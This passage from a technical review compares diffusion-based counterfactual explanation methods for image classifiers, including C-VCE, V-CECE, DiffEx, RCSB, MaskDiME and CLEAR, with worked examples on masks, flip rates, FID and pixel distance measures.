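where x is the code of the original photograph and xₜ the current noisy code. This is the noise that xₜ would have to contain if the original were its clean version. Suppose the original value is 1.0, the signal factor is 0.64 and the edit has pushed the noisy value up to 1.3. The anchor noise is (1.3 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.83, and the clean estimate is (1.3 − 0.6 × 0.83) / 0.8 = 1.0. The estimate always equals the original, however far the edit has moved the noisy value.

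Oueslati and colleagues derive this term by multiplying two probability distributions, one that favours the target concepts and one that favours the original. In noise predictions, the multiplication becomes a sum, so both would act everywhere. Near the end of denoising, however, the pull of the anchor becomes so strong that it could undo the edit. The final version therefore uses the mask to choose between them:

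ε̂ = mask · ε̂ guided + (1 − mask) · anchor noise

Inside the mask, no term pulls the face back towards the original, so closeness depends mainly on how many locations the mask opens.

To build the mask, C-VCE estimates the clean code and computes the gradient of the target concept's probability with respect to each value in the code. It divides these gradients by the largest absolute value and allows changes only where the result exceeds 0.1. For example, gradients of 0.50, 0.04 and −0.40 become 1.00, 0.08 and −0.80, so only the first location can change. The third can't, although the classifier is almost as sensitive there, because the published formula applies the threshold to signed values. A negative gradient only means that the value has to fall instead of rise to make the concept more probable, so this looks like a flaw, unless the software differs from the formula.

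### Results on smiles

Oueslati and colleagues compared C-VCE with a version of DVCE that works on compressed codes. Both methods had to make unsmiling CelebA faces smile:

| Measure | C-VCE | Latent DVCE |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0.0156 | 0.0227 |
| L2 distance | 0.0389 | 0.0428 |
| Flip rate | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Same person, according to a face-recognition network | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Images in which a face detector failed | 2.4% | 3.8% |

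C-VCE's L1 distance was 31% lower than DVCE's, but its L2 distance, which gives more weight to large changes, was only 9% lower. This suggests that C-VCE leaves more of the picture almost untouched and changes the rest about as strongly as DVCE does. A mask would have this effect with or without a concept layer. DVCE has no mask, so the comparison can't be used to measure how much the concepts contribute.

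C-VCE was also more stable under stronger guidance. When Oueslati and colleagues pushed latent DVCE towards a flip rate of 100%, its images developed glowing teeth and white patches, while C-VCE's smiles grew gradually. They tested C-VCE only on CelebA and compared it only with latent DVCE.

### Which classifier the images explain

Oueslati and colleagues say that C-VCE builds the classifier into the generator, so the classifier being explained would be the concept head. But in their overview of the method, the gradient for the mask comes from an external classifier, and they also measure the flip rate with an external one.

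An external classifier can therefore influence where the image changes, but not what appears there. The denoising network generates the smile, based on what it learned about smiles from CelebA's labels. As with TIME, a changed label doesn't show which part of the smile the classifier responds to.

The images therefore explain at most C-VCE's own concept head, and only indirectly, because C-VCE overwrites the head's estimate instead of searching for an image that would change it. Unlike the bird classifier, C-VCE also has no second stage that works out a label from several concepts. "Smiling" is both the concept and the decision, so the explanation is circular. It would be more informative to switch on "eyeglasses" and record how the prediction of a separate age classifier changes.

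### Adding a beard to women

The hardest test for C-VCE was adding a beard to women while keeping them female, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. The baseline, Latent DVCE, had a flip rate of 74.8%, compared with 1.3% for C-VCE. The beards from Latent DVCE looked pasted on, while C-VCE generally added no beard.

Oueslati and colleagues count this result in C-VCE's favour, arguing that the method has learned which attributes occur together and doesn't make edits that contradict the data. The argument is partly convincing, because a counterfactual image is supposed to be realistic. When a beard is badly drawn, the classifier may also be responding to the drawing errors, so the baseline's 74.8% isn't a reliable measure of how it treats bearded women.

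But without such an image, the user can't find out what they wanted to know, which is how the classifier would treat it. Some women have beards. A classifier trained on CelebA may have learned to recognise beards partly by other signs of a male face, and it might then fail to detect a beard on a woman. This would be a shortcut, and a counterfactual image could help reveal it. C-VCE can't produce the image because it has learned the same correlation from the same photographs.

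The failure to add a beard isn't obvious from the output either. The average L1 distance in the beard test was 0.0182, more than in the successful smile edits, so the faces did change. Part of the difference may come from stronger guidance, since the published beard example uses a weight of 5. A user who receives a slightly altered face without a beard might conclude that the classifier ignores beards, even though it was never given a face with one.

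The same tendency affects edits that succeed. When Oueslati and colleagues switched "male" on, C-VCE removed make-up but kept long hair, because CelebA contains men with long hair. If a gender classifier then changed its answer, either the missing make-up or the altered face shape could be the reason. Under Wachter and colleagues' definition, everything else should stay constant, but C-VCE also changes whatever usually accompanies the chosen attribute.

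Oueslati and colleagues consider C-VCE promising for medical images because it stays consistent with the training data. However, doctors have particular reason to ask how the classifier would respond to an unusual combination of findings in a scan, and a method that avoids rare combinations is least likely to show them this.

### An ordered list of edits to a scene

Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, keep the image editor separate from the classifier and use only the classifier's answers. Their concepts are the objects that people have marked in each photograph. The method works in four stages:

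1. Find the photograph from the target class whose objects are most similar to those in the original.
2. Work out the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one list of objects into the other.
3. Put these edits in order.
4. Carry them out one at a time, asking the classifier for a label after each, and stop when the label changes or no edits are left.

V-CECE measures a substitution by the distance between the two words in WordNet, and an insertion or deletion by the distance from the word to the top of the hierarchy. Suppose a street scene labelled "stop" contains a car and a person, and the most similar "move" scene contains only a bicycle. If replacing the car with the bicycle has a distance of 4 and deleting the person has a distance of 7, the total is 11. Replacing the person with the bicycle (10) and deleting the car (8) would total 18, so V-CECE chooses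 the first option. Users can rule out an impossible edit by giving it an infinite distance.

Spanos and colleagues tried three ways of ordering the edits. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that processes images and text, picks the next edit based on the current picture. In the second, V-CECE ranks edits by how consistently they occur across all images of the class. The third takes the edits proposed for the individual image and sorts them by that ranking.

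To remove a car from an image, one network finds it and another traces its outline. An inpainting model, a diffusion model that repaints a marked area, then fills the space. The language model Claude suggests what was probably behind the car or, when an object is being added, where it should go.

Spanos and colleagues describe V-CECE's set of edits as provably minimal and guaranteed to change the class if all of them are applied, but this is true only of the lists of objects. After all the edits, the list matches that of a real photograph with the target label, but the edited picture still differs from that photograph. When V-CECE was used to explain DenseNet's stop-or-move decisions, 11% to 15% of the photographs kept their label, depending on the order of the edits. The proof also concerns distances between words, which may be unrelated to what affects the classifier's decisions.

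The flip rates for DenseNet, 84.8% to 88.9%, were slightly higher than TIME's, but the images were much less realistic, with an FID between 82 and 99 compared with TIME's 51.5. Changing the label took about five edits. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the classifier being explained, the best ordering flipped 98.1% of the labels after an average of 2.4 edits, with an FID of 42.8. Spanos and colleagues take this contrast as evidence that DenseNet doesn't use concepts the way people do.

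In one example, V-CECE removed the car blocking the road in the first step, but DenseNet's prediction changed to "move" only after the sixth. By then a pavement and a building had also disappeared, and the inpainting model had left a halo in the picture. Every intended edit had a name, but the list of edits doesn't show which one mattered, and an unlisted change such as the halo may have flipped the label.

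The general ranking is more useful for finding biases because it combines many images. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, removing cars, poles, streetlights and people most often changed the decision from "stop" to "move". For the smaller Claude 3 Haiku, vegetation was also among the most common concepts, although roadside plants are not a reason to stop. The ranking for DenseNet was less consistent.

### Searching a hierarchy of described features

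Object lists leave out colours, shapes and styles. *Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2025) presents DiffEx, a method that gets a richer vocabulary by giving the language model GPT-4 a few images and asking for features that an image editor could change, sorted from broad to narrow. For faces, one branch runs from "accessories" through "facewear" to "sunglasses".

Testing every combination would take too long, so DiffEx uses a beam search, which follows only the most promising branches. It edits a set of sample photographs for each broad group, measures the effect on the classifier and keeps the strongest groups. It then adds narrower features from the next level and keeps those that have more influence than their parent. DiffEx needs only the classifier's scores, and it measures influence as

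influence = | average score after the edit − average score before |

With this formula, opposite effects cancel out. If glasses raise the score for "old" by 0.3 on half the faces and lower it by 0.3 on the other half, their influence is zero. The 2024 preprint by Kazimi and colleagues defined influence as the average of the absolute changes, which would give 0.3 here. The published formula is better for finding consistent effects, while the earlier one would also detect features whose effect depends on the face.

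The search can also discard a feature too early. A group such as "mouth features" has no clear way to be drawn, unlike a goatee, yet if the group gets a weak result, the search drops every feature below it. A search that drops weak features may also never try two that have a strong effect together. Kazimi and colleagues found that changing the lip colour or the eye make-up alone hardly affected an age classifier, while changing both made the person seem much younger to it.

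DiffEx found plausible biases. Glasses lowered the age classifier's score for "young", and a collar made a cat-or-dog classifier more likely to predict "dog", perhaps because more dogs than cats wore collars in the training photographs. In a stronger test, described in the supplement to *Explaining in Diffusion*, the researchers retrained the classifiers after adding 100 counterfactuals with a fringe or make-up to the training data. The age classifier's accuracy for people with a fringe rose from 68% to 96%, which suggests that fringes had been causing errors.

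A low score is harder to interpret than a high one because the image editor may have failed to make the change. It failed to add a mole, a nose ring or large earlobes, so low scores for these concepts would not be evidence that the classifier ignores them. Successful edits can also change unrelated features. In a study with 50 people, participants rated how well the edits avoided this at about 3.2 out of 5 for both faces and birds.

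Another 35 people had to identify which feature of a bird an explanation highlighted. They were right 88% of the time with DiffEx, 77% with StylEx (an earlier GAN-based method) and 53% with Grad-CAM. But participants using DiffEx saw the name of the edited feature next to the image, so they could read the answer there. Their accuracy therefore doesn't show that the name correctly describes what the classifier uses.

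### Finding directions first and naming them afterwards

A method can also look for changes that recur across many counterfactuals and name them afterwards, rather than start with a vocabulary. Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues do this for a skin lesion classifier in *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*. Their method, CDLC, first makes gradient-guided counterfactuals for the training images. It then encodes each original and its counterfactual as vectors of 4,096 numbers and subtracts one vector from the other.

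CDLC scales every difference to length 1, so only its direction counts. For example, the differences (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). A clustering algorithm groups similar directions, and the average of each group becomes a candidate concept. To find out what a concept means, the researchers add it to the codes of new images, decode the results and describe what they see, such as "reddish core with blue-gray dots" for basal cell carcinoma.

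The six published directions raised the probability of their target class in 70% to 85% of test images. This is a weaker standard than flipping the classifier's prediction, and a direction unrelated to the class might raise the probability in about half the images by chance. The codes also preserve position, so the same change in two places produces two directions. This may be why four of the six descriptions refer to the core or centre of the lesion, where changes from many photographs would overlap.

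Many directions added pink or violet tones, whatever the target class. Varshney and colleagues offer three possible explanations: a tendency of the generator, a colour correlation that the classifier has learned, or a real sign of disease. They say they therefore relied on structure and texture rather than colour, yet three of their six descriptions contain the word "purplish" or "pinkish". No dermatologist has checked the descriptions. CDLC also found no reliable direction for moles, the most common class in the data, probably because too few counterfactuals targeted moles.

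Clustering took about 15 minutes on an ordinary processor, but generating the counterfactuals for melanoma alone took more than 42 hours on a graphics card. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, avoid this long generation time. Their method, DiDAE, edits the list of numbers that a general-purpose image model such as CLIP uses to represent a picture, and a diffusion model turns the edited list back into an image. DiDAE aligns the directions of its edits with attribute labels if they are available, and otherwise uses the directions in which the lists vary most.

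To explain a particular classifier, DiDAE first fits a linear copy of it to these descriptions. It then moves along one direction v until the copy's score is reversed:

change = −2 · ⟨w, z⟩ / ⟨w, v⟩ · v

Here z is the description of the image and w contains the weights of the linear copy. Suppose the score ⟨w, z⟩ for "blond" is −2. If one step in the direction for hair colour raises the score by 1, four steps bring it to 2. If a step in the direction for make-up raises it by only 0.25, the same change takes 16 steps, which may produce a description that the diffusion model can't draw properly.

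DiDAE produced about 12 faces per second, compared with one every 50 seconds for SCE, the method of Bender and colleagues that searches on a smoothed classifier. But only 42% of its images changed the predictions of both the explained classifier and a second network trained to imitate it, compared with 92% for SCE. Part of this gap may come from DiDAE's linear copy of the classifier, which can't represent everything a deep network does.

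### Finding a feature that nobody expected

The methods differ most in what they could discover:

| Method | Source of the concepts | Access to the explained classifier | Can it find an unexpected feature? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-VCE | Labelled attributes | Gradients, if an external classifier supplies the mask | No, only the labelled attributes |
| V-CECE | Objects marked in the images | Answers only | Only an object that someone has marked |
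| DiffEx | A list written by GPT-4 | Scores only | Only if it is on the list and the editor can draw it |
| CDLC | Clusters of counterfactual edits | Gradients | Yes, but someone has to interpret it |
| DiDAE | Labels, or the main variations in an image model's descriptions | Scores only | Yes, if it works without labels and the image model registers the feature |

With a long list, DiffEx can find that collars matter even if nobody suspected it, but only if the list includes a word for them. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) loosens this restriction by letting the classifier influence the words. It adjusts text prompts until the resulting images strongly activate the classifier, and a language model then turns the findings into a written explanation.

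The evidence for methods without a fixed vocabulary is weaker than a reader might conclude from the table. In a test on synthetic images of squares, DiDAE found separate directions for the brightness of the square and of the background without using labels, although it mixed up horizontal and vertical position. However, the descriptions came from a network trained to predict exactly these four properties. Finding an unknown shortcut among CLIP's descriptions of real photographs is much harder.

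After a method discovers a direction, researchers still have to find out whether the classifier uses the feature they see in it. Varshney and colleagues suggest checking the violet tones in the skin lesions by repeating the analysis in greyscale. If a direction still raised the probability of melanoma without colour, the violet could not be the whole explanation.

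## Restricting where the image may change

Varshney and colleagues suggest repeating an analysis in greyscale, which rules out colour changes across the whole image. A more common precaution is to prevent any change in most of the image by giving the generator an edit mask, a map of the locations it may alter. CoLa-DCE's location limit, C-VCE's gradient mask and FiRe's masks all serve this purpose.

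*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski et al., 2024) gives the fullest argument for such limits. It starts with a photograph of a jay that an earlier method had edited until the classifier labelled it a bulbul. The edit had changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Any one of these changes, or some combination of them, could have caused the new label. A viewer who already assumes that the head matters most will notice the new head and take it as confirmation.

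The label still became "bulbul" when Sobieski and colleagues allowed changes only to the head or only to the body. Each of these images leaves far fewer possible causes of the new label than the unrestricted one.

Their definition adds a condition to the usual problem. With R for a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the counterfactual x′ has to satisfy

f(x′) = y′ and (1 − R) · x′ = (1 − R) · x

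so every pixel outside the region keeps its original value.

### Repainting a fixed region

RCSB, the method of Sobieski and colleagues, is a form of inpainting. It uses an Image-to-Image Schrödinger Bridge, a relative of diffusion models that learns from pairs of damaged and complete pictures and starts from the damaged one instead of from pure noise. Here the damaged picture x₁ has noise inside the region and the original photograph around it. On the way from the complete picture x₀ to x₁, the state at time t is

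xₜ = x₀ + t · (x₁ − x₀)

At t = 0.6, a pixel inside the region with an original value of 1.0 and a noise value of −0.5 has the value 1.0 + 0.6 × (−1.5) = 0.1. Outside the region, x₀ and x₁ are equal, so pixels keep their original values at every t. Because the classifier receives an image with noise only inside the region, its gradient should be more reliable than on an image that is noisy all over.

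RCSB then works as follows:

1. Mix noise into the region, for example up to t = 0.6. A lower starting time preserves more of the original content.
2. Estimate the complete picture and compute the classifier's gradient on it.
3. Smooth the gradient with running averages from earlier steps, and divide it by the length of the first gradient.
4. Shift the current state along the result and take one step towards the complete picture.
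5. Return to step 2, for 100 steps in total.

Only the size of the region and the starting time limit how much the image changes, with no penalty for distance from the original.

RCSB finds a region automatically using Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a series of images from a blank one to the photograph. The highest-scoring pixels form scattered dots, so RCSB divides the image into square cells, adds up the absolute scores in each and keeps the highest-scoring cells until they cover a chosen share of the image. With cells 16 pixels wide, a 256-by-256-pixel image has 256 cells, and a region of 5% contains about 13. In a photograph of a squirrel, the selected cells covered the head.

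Users can also name an object and let a segmentation model outline it, or paint the region by hand. In a picture of lemons among other fruit, Sobieski and colleagues restricted the edit to the lemons, and the label changed to "orange" when the lemons became more orange. Using hand-painted regions, they changed the label from "cat" to "tiger" by giving either the paws or the snout a tiger's colouring. Turning just one of the cucumbers in a picture into a zucchini changed the label to "zucchini".

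### What a changed label in one region proves

Sobieski and colleagues argue that a user can state with certainty that the new prediction depends on the changes in the region, and that this permits causal conclusions about the classifier. This is correct in a narrow sense, because if only the pixels in the region differ, something in the region changed the label, given the rest of the photograph. But many things in the region may differ, such as the colour, the stripes and the outline of the paws. The region may also contain an adversarial pattern, since a mask confines such patterns to the region but does not remove them.

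It doesn't follow that the original label depended on the region. Sobieski and colleagues paired photographs at random with irregular masks, to imitate regions drawn by users, and otherwise kept the settings of the automatic method. The flip rates were:

| Task | Automatic region, 20% of the image | Random mask, 10–20% | Automatic region, 30% | Random mask, 20–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 97.4% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 92.2% |
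| Cheetah and cougar | 99.9% | 96.6% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 100% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.3% |

They present these results as evidence that the method is versatile. The results also mean that strong enough guidance from the classifier can change the label from almost any part of the image. The random masks were smaller on average than the automatic regions, so size may explain part of even this modest gap. Masks this large probably overlap the animal in most photographs, which makes the comparison less damaging than it looks. Still, a user who paints a region and gets a new label has learned only that changes there can alter the decision. For example, the cat becomes a tiger when either its paws or its snout is changed, so neither part can be the only reason for the original label.

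### Masks from the difference between two images

ACE, the method that runs an adversarial attack through a denoiser, makes its mask after the edit. Jeanneret and colleagues noticed that the denoiser could change a person's hairstyle when the target was a smile. They therefore treat the result of the search as a draft and clean it up:

1. Compute how much each pixel differs between the draft and the original.
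2. Widen the bright areas of this difference map and apply a threshold, which gives a mask m.
3. Add noise to the draft, up to the level used in the search.
4. Combine it with an equally noisy copy of the original: m · draft + (1 − m) · original.
5. Denoise the combination by one step, and return to step 4 until no noise is left.

The procedure adapts RePaint, an inpainting technique. The denoiser processes both parts together at every step, so it can smooth the transition between them. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) uses the same mask and repainting for models that predict a number instead of a class.

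On CelebA, repainting lowered the FID from 1.87 to 1.27 for smiles and from 3.93 to 2.08 for age. Weng and colleagues object that no classifier guides the repainting, so the label could change back. This hardly ever happened in Jeanneret and colleagues' ablation, where the flip rate went from 99.82% to 99.86% for smiles and from 99.55% to 99.35% for age. Weng and colleagues measured lower flip rates for ACE, 97.6% for smiles and only 77.5% for age with the L2 distance, which the age ablation appears to have used. Their figures cover the whole method, so they don't show whether repainting caused the lower rates.

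Luu and colleagues raise a more basic problem in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*. A difference map records how much a pixel changed, which may have little to do with whether the change mattered to the classifier. Suppose the denoiser changes the hair by 0.3 and the search changes the mouth by 0.2. A threshold of 0.25 then keeps the new hair and restores the original mouth.

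FastDiME avoids the unguided final stage by recomputing a difference mask at every step in the second half of denoising, while the classifier's guidance continues. However, Guo and colleagues found that edits made with this kind of mask were almost as dispersed as edits made without one. Weng and colleagues got better images by taking the mask from a finished first run and keeping it fixed during a second run. This lowered the FID for smiles from 4.18 to 3.33, but increased the time for 1,000 faces from 46 to 78 minutes.

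### Masks from a saliency map

Luu and colleagues' own method, ECED, chooses the region before the edit. It uses Score-CAM, a saliency method that weights each of the classifier's activation maps by its influence on the score. ECED computes the saliency map for the original label and allows changes wherever its value exceeds 0.5. Luu and colleagues chose the original label because they want to replace the features that identify the current class. For similar classes, such as Egyptian and Persian cats, the maps for the original and target labels overlap anyway.

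ECED uses Stable Diffusion to edit a compressed code of the image, and sets the classifier's gradient to zero outside the mask. Luu and colleagues prove that the remaining gradient v always lies less than 90° from the full gradient u. Since v equals u inside the mask and is zero elsewhere, their inner product is a sum of squares. For example, if u = (3, 4) and the mask keeps only the first value, then v = (3, 0), the inner product is 9 and the angle is 53°. A small step against v therefore lowers the loss, unless the gradient is zero everywhere inside the mask.

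The proof does not guarantee that the region has room for the features of the target class. In a test on 100 images, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 shrank the region and cut the flip rate from 100% to 95%.

Sobieski and colleagues object in general to using Stable Diffusion to generate counterfactuals. It was trained on about 5 billion images, compared with about a million for an ImageNet classifier, so it may draw features that are absent from the classifier's training data. RCSB's generator is trained on the same data as the classifier, which avoids this mismatch but makes it more likely that both models learn the same shortcuts.

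### Recomputing the mask at every step

A region chosen from the original photograph may no longer fit once the edit is under way. MaskDiME, Guo and colleagues' method, therefore makes two new masks at every denoising step. Let zₜ be the noisy image, xₜ the current clean picture, x the original photograph and z̃ₜ the original with noise added for step t. The method first measures how sensitive the classification loss is to each pixel, averaging over the three colour channels:

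Gₜ = average of |∇L_class(xₜ)| / √aₜ

The noisy-level mask Mᶻ is 1 for the k% of pixels with the highest values. The clean-level mask Mˣ keeps only a fraction ρ of these, again those with the highest values. MaskDiME widens both masks slightly and then updates the noisy image and the clean picture:

zₜ₋₁ = Mᶻ · N(μ − Σ · ∇z, Σ) + (1 − Mᶻ) · z̃ₜ₋₁

xₜ₋₁ = Mˣ · x̂₀ + (1 − Mˣ) · x

N(…) is the same random draw as in DiME, and x̂₀ is the usual clean-image estimate, computed from zₜ₋₁. The guidance ∇z is the gradient of the whole loss at the clean picture, multiplied by s/√aₜ, where s is the guidance strength.

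Suppose a corner of the mouth lies in both masks, a spot on the cheek only in Mᶻ and a strand of hair in neither. All three have an original value of 0.2, and the new clean estimates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.25. In the next clean picture, their values are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In the noisy image, the edits to the mouth and cheek remain, while the hair returns to its noisy original. At the last step z̃₀ is the photograph, so the finished image matches the photograph outside the last mask. An early edit disappears if its location later drops out of the mask.

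Guo and colleagues introduced the smaller mask because the classifier's gradient weakened as the clean picture approached the target class, and the terms that pull the image back towards the original then outweighed it. The smaller mask exposes the classifier to less of the edit, which keeps its gradient strong for longer.

Their ablation on CelebA smiles, with the same guidance strength of 8 for the unmasked and adaptive versions, gave these results:

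| Mask | FID | Flip rate | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.94 | 100% | 5.71 |
| Fixed | 4.21 | 99.7% | 2.98 |
| Adaptive, same size for both images (ρ = 1) | 0.71 | 100% | 2.66 |
| Adaptive, smaller for the clean picture (ρ = 0.5) | 0.71 | 100% | 2.78 |

Any mask lowers FID partly by leaving original pixels in place. The fixed mask does this too, but the adaptive versions still have much better FID. The smaller clean-level mask had no effect on FID, but it raised another score from 0.81 to 0.87. This score measures how quickly the classifier's output shifts as pixels from the counterfactual are copied into the original, starting with the most altered.

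CLEAR shows a similar pattern. When Zeng and colleagues kept its first mask throughout, the FID for CelebA-HQ smiles rose from 2.18 to 3.40 and the flip rate fell from 99.6% to 93.7%.

MaskDiME's final mask can be much larger than its stated size. For smiles, k is 5%, or about 819 pixels in a 128 by 128 face image, but the widening step turns each pixel into a 5 by 5 block. The mask grows to only about 6% of the image if the 819 pixels form a compact patch, but it could cover most of the face if they are scattered.

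### Why compressed codes change the background

In latent diffusion, a mask on the code doesn't fully protect the background. If the encoder shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 8, each position in the code represents a patch of 64 pixels, or 192 colour values, often with only four numbers. The decoder can rebuild the patch only approximately, so fine details change even where the code is unedited. The decoder also uses neighbouring positions to draw each patch, so an edit inside the mask can change pixels beyond its edge.

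For each photograph, ECED reduces the error by adjusting the decoder and the background part of the code over 500 optimisation steps. In a sample of 100 images, the mean squared error in the background was 0.0050 after this adjustment and 0.0081 in the finished counterfactual. ECED takes about 150 seconds per image.

CLEAR simply copies the original pixels back. At each step it computes a Grad-CAM map for the target class, keeps the highest-scoring pixels, discards all but the largest connected piece and widens that piece slightly. It then averages the mask over each patch to fit the code. If 16 of a patch's 64 pixels lie in the mask, the patch receives a quarter of the classifier's push. Outside the mask, the code follows the flow model without guidance. At the end, CLEAR decodes the code into an image x₁ and combines it with the photograph x:

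x′ = M · x₁ + (1 − M) · x

Without this last step, the mean squared error outside the mask was 0.011 and the FID rose from 2.18 to 3.52. The step reduces the error to zero because it copies those pixels from the original image, so a mask over a person's ear would also give zero error. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an error of zero doesn't show whether the mask is in the right place or whether the picture is continuous at the mask's edge.

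Copying pixels back could create a faint seam that the classifier might respond to. CLEAR reduces this risk by also combining the decoded picture with the photograph before every gradient computation. When Zeng and colleagues gave the classifier the full decoded picture instead, the FID rose to 9.74 and the number of changed attributes rose from 1.30 to 3.07.

### Changes that do not fit into one region

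A mask works well for smiles because most of a smile lies around the mouth. Age is harder, as Jeanneret and colleagues observed, because its signs cover more of the face. MaskDiME widens its mask from 5% for smiles to 10% for age, and CLEAR widens its mask from 5% to 12%. CLEAR keeps only one connected region, so it can't change wrinkles around the eyes and grey hair at the temples unless that region contains both. It still flipped 100% of the age labels, so one region was evidently enough to change each decision, but a viewer could easily conclude that the classifier ignores the other regions.

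A mask can cause a more serious error when the classifier relies on a property of the whole image. Suppose its score is the average brightness, and the label changes when this rises by 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1. Without a mask, every pixel has to become 0.02 brighter, which is barely visible. With a mask covering 5% of the image, the pixels inside it have to become 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4 brighter. This creates a conspicuous bright patch, and a viewer could wrongly conclude that the classifier responds to something at that spot. The same error could occur if the classifier relied on scanner grain, blur or a colour cast.

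Guo and colleagues warn that with many classes, as in ImageNet, the gradient can be spatially inconsistent and put MaskDiME's mask in the wrong place. Recomputing the mask is not always better than using a fixed region, as RCSB does. For changes between zebras and sorrel horses, MaskDiME had a worse FID than RCSB (32.5 compared with 8.0), but on CelebA smiles it had a better one (0.71 compared with 2.98).

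The mask probably explains only a small part of the ImageNet gap. Sobieski and colleagues tried 11 attribution methods in RCSB on the zebra task. Plain gradients, the closest equivalent to MaskDiME's map, gave an FID of 15.2, compared with 9.5 for Integrated Gradients. Changing the generator had a larger effect. The FID rose to 42.5 when they replaced the Schrödinger Bridge with DDRM, another inpainting method, and kept their guidance and automatic regions.

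### When the mask contains part of the answer

A saliency map is itself an explanation of the classifier, and it may be wrong. If it misses a feature the classifier uses, the generator can't change that feature and the counterfactual can't reveal it. For example, if a classifier distinguishes zebras from horses partly by the landscape, a mask that allows changes only to the animal hides this. Jeanneret and colleagues found that their ImageNet classifier did use context.

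A successful edit doesn't show that the attribution map describes the classifier accurately. In Sobieski and colleagues' comparison, all 11 attribution methods led to flip rates between 86.0% and 98.4%. Plain gradients had the highest flip rate and the worst FID, while layer-wise relevance propagation had the best FID, 7.5, and a flip rate of 93.6%. Neither flip rate nor FID shows which map best describes the classifier.

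Luu and colleagues checked ECED by computing new Score-CAM maps for some finished counterfactuals, and the maps highlighted the edited features. But Score-CAM was also used to choose where to edit, so any bias it has towards certain areas would affect both the choice of region and the check. An independent check would need at least a different attribution method.

The class label used for the map also affects which regions can change. ECED's map for the original class highlights features to replace, but it may miss an empty area where the target class requires something new, such as a hat. CLEAR's map for the target class may highlight such an area. However, updating this map can keep a poorly placed mask where it is, because target features that appear inside the mask can raise the map's values there.

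### Choosing a mask and checking it

When the question is about a particular object, such as whether changing the lemons would alter the label, a drawn or segmented region is the natural choice, because the mask's position is then part of the question rather than a finding. When the aim is to discover what the classifier uses, it is safer to start with an unmasked counterfactual, even a messy one, and compare it with results from two or three different kinds of mask. A feature that changes in all of them is a better candidate than one that changes only with a mask made from a single map.

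The width can be set by trying several values on a sample of images. Zeng and colleagues did this for CelebA-HQ smiles:

| Share of pixels kept | FID | Flip rate | Attributes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2.12 | 88.0% | 1.29 |
| 5% | 2.18 | 99.6% | 1.30 |
| 8% | 2.63 | 99.6% | 1.48 |

Here 5% is the obvious choice, because many fewer images flip with a narrower mask and no more flip with a wider one. For zebras and horses, widening RCSB's region from 10% to 15% with other settings unchanged raised the flip rate from 94.3% to 99.5% and the FID from 10.8 to 13.5. The best width for one task is a poor guide to the best width for another, and some photographs may need a wider mask than the one that works best on average.

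If widening the mask slightly raises the flip rate sharply, that suggests the narrower mask cut off something useful. In a single image, the signs of this are a change that stops abruptly at the mask's edge or looks exaggerated inside it, like the bright patch in the example above. If the mask jumps between distant parts of the image from step to step, the gradient is probably too noisy to guide it.

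Two further tests can show that a plausible-looking mask is in the wrong place. The first repeats the edit with a mask of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. If the label changes just as easily, the original position has no special importance. The second inverts the mask, so that everything except the chosen region may change. If a smaller change then flips the label, the classifier depends heavily on something outside the region.

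With latent diffusion, another useful check is to encode and decode the original photograph without editing it, then paste the result inside the mask. If the label changes, the compression or the seam caused it.

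## Deciding how small the change should be

A mask limits where an image can change, but not how much. Within a region around the mouth, a method could turn up the corners slightly or draw a broad grin, and the classifier might label both faces "smiling". Wachter and colleagues' definition favours the smaller change. Applying it requires a measure of size, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that the choice of measure strongly affects the results.

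### Distances between pixels

The most common distances belong to one family:

Lp distance = (Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The sum runs over all pixel values. With p = 1, the formula gives the L1 distance, and with p = 2 it gives the L2 or Euclidean distance, which gives large changes more weight. A third measure, often written L0, counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changed.

Consider a grey image of 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two edits that both change its label. Edit A changes 4 pixels by 0.5 each, and edit B changes all 100 by 0.015 each:

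| Measure | Edit A | Edit B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 4 | 100 |
| L1 distance | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 100 × 0.015 = 1.5 |
| L2 distance | √(4 × 0.5²) = 1.0 | √(100 × 0.015²) = 0.15 |

B is the smaller edit by both distances, but a person can see only A, because B's change of 0.015 is about four of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. A search that minimises either distance would therefore choose B, which looks like an adversarial example. The two distances can also rank the edits differently. If B changed every pixel by 0.03, its L1 distance would be 3.0 and its L2 distance 0.3, so A would be smaller by L1 and B by L2.

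The choice of distance visibly affects the images. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) changed the pixels of ImageNet photographs directly, without a generative model. They looked for the image with the highest target-class probability within a fixed distance of the original, and explained a robust classifier so that the changes would be visible. Single pixels took on extreme, unnatural colours under an L1 limit, while an L2 limit let the changes spread into the background. A limit on the L1.5 distance, which lies between the two, kept most of the changes on the object.

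To see how the choice of distance affects which pixels change, suppose a simplified classifier's score is a weighted sum in which three pixels have weights of 3, 2 and 1. For a given L2 distance, the score rises most if the pixels change in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. For a given L1.5 distance, the best ratio is 9 : 4 : 1. For a given L1 distance, it is best to change only the first pixel until it reaches black or white, and then the second.

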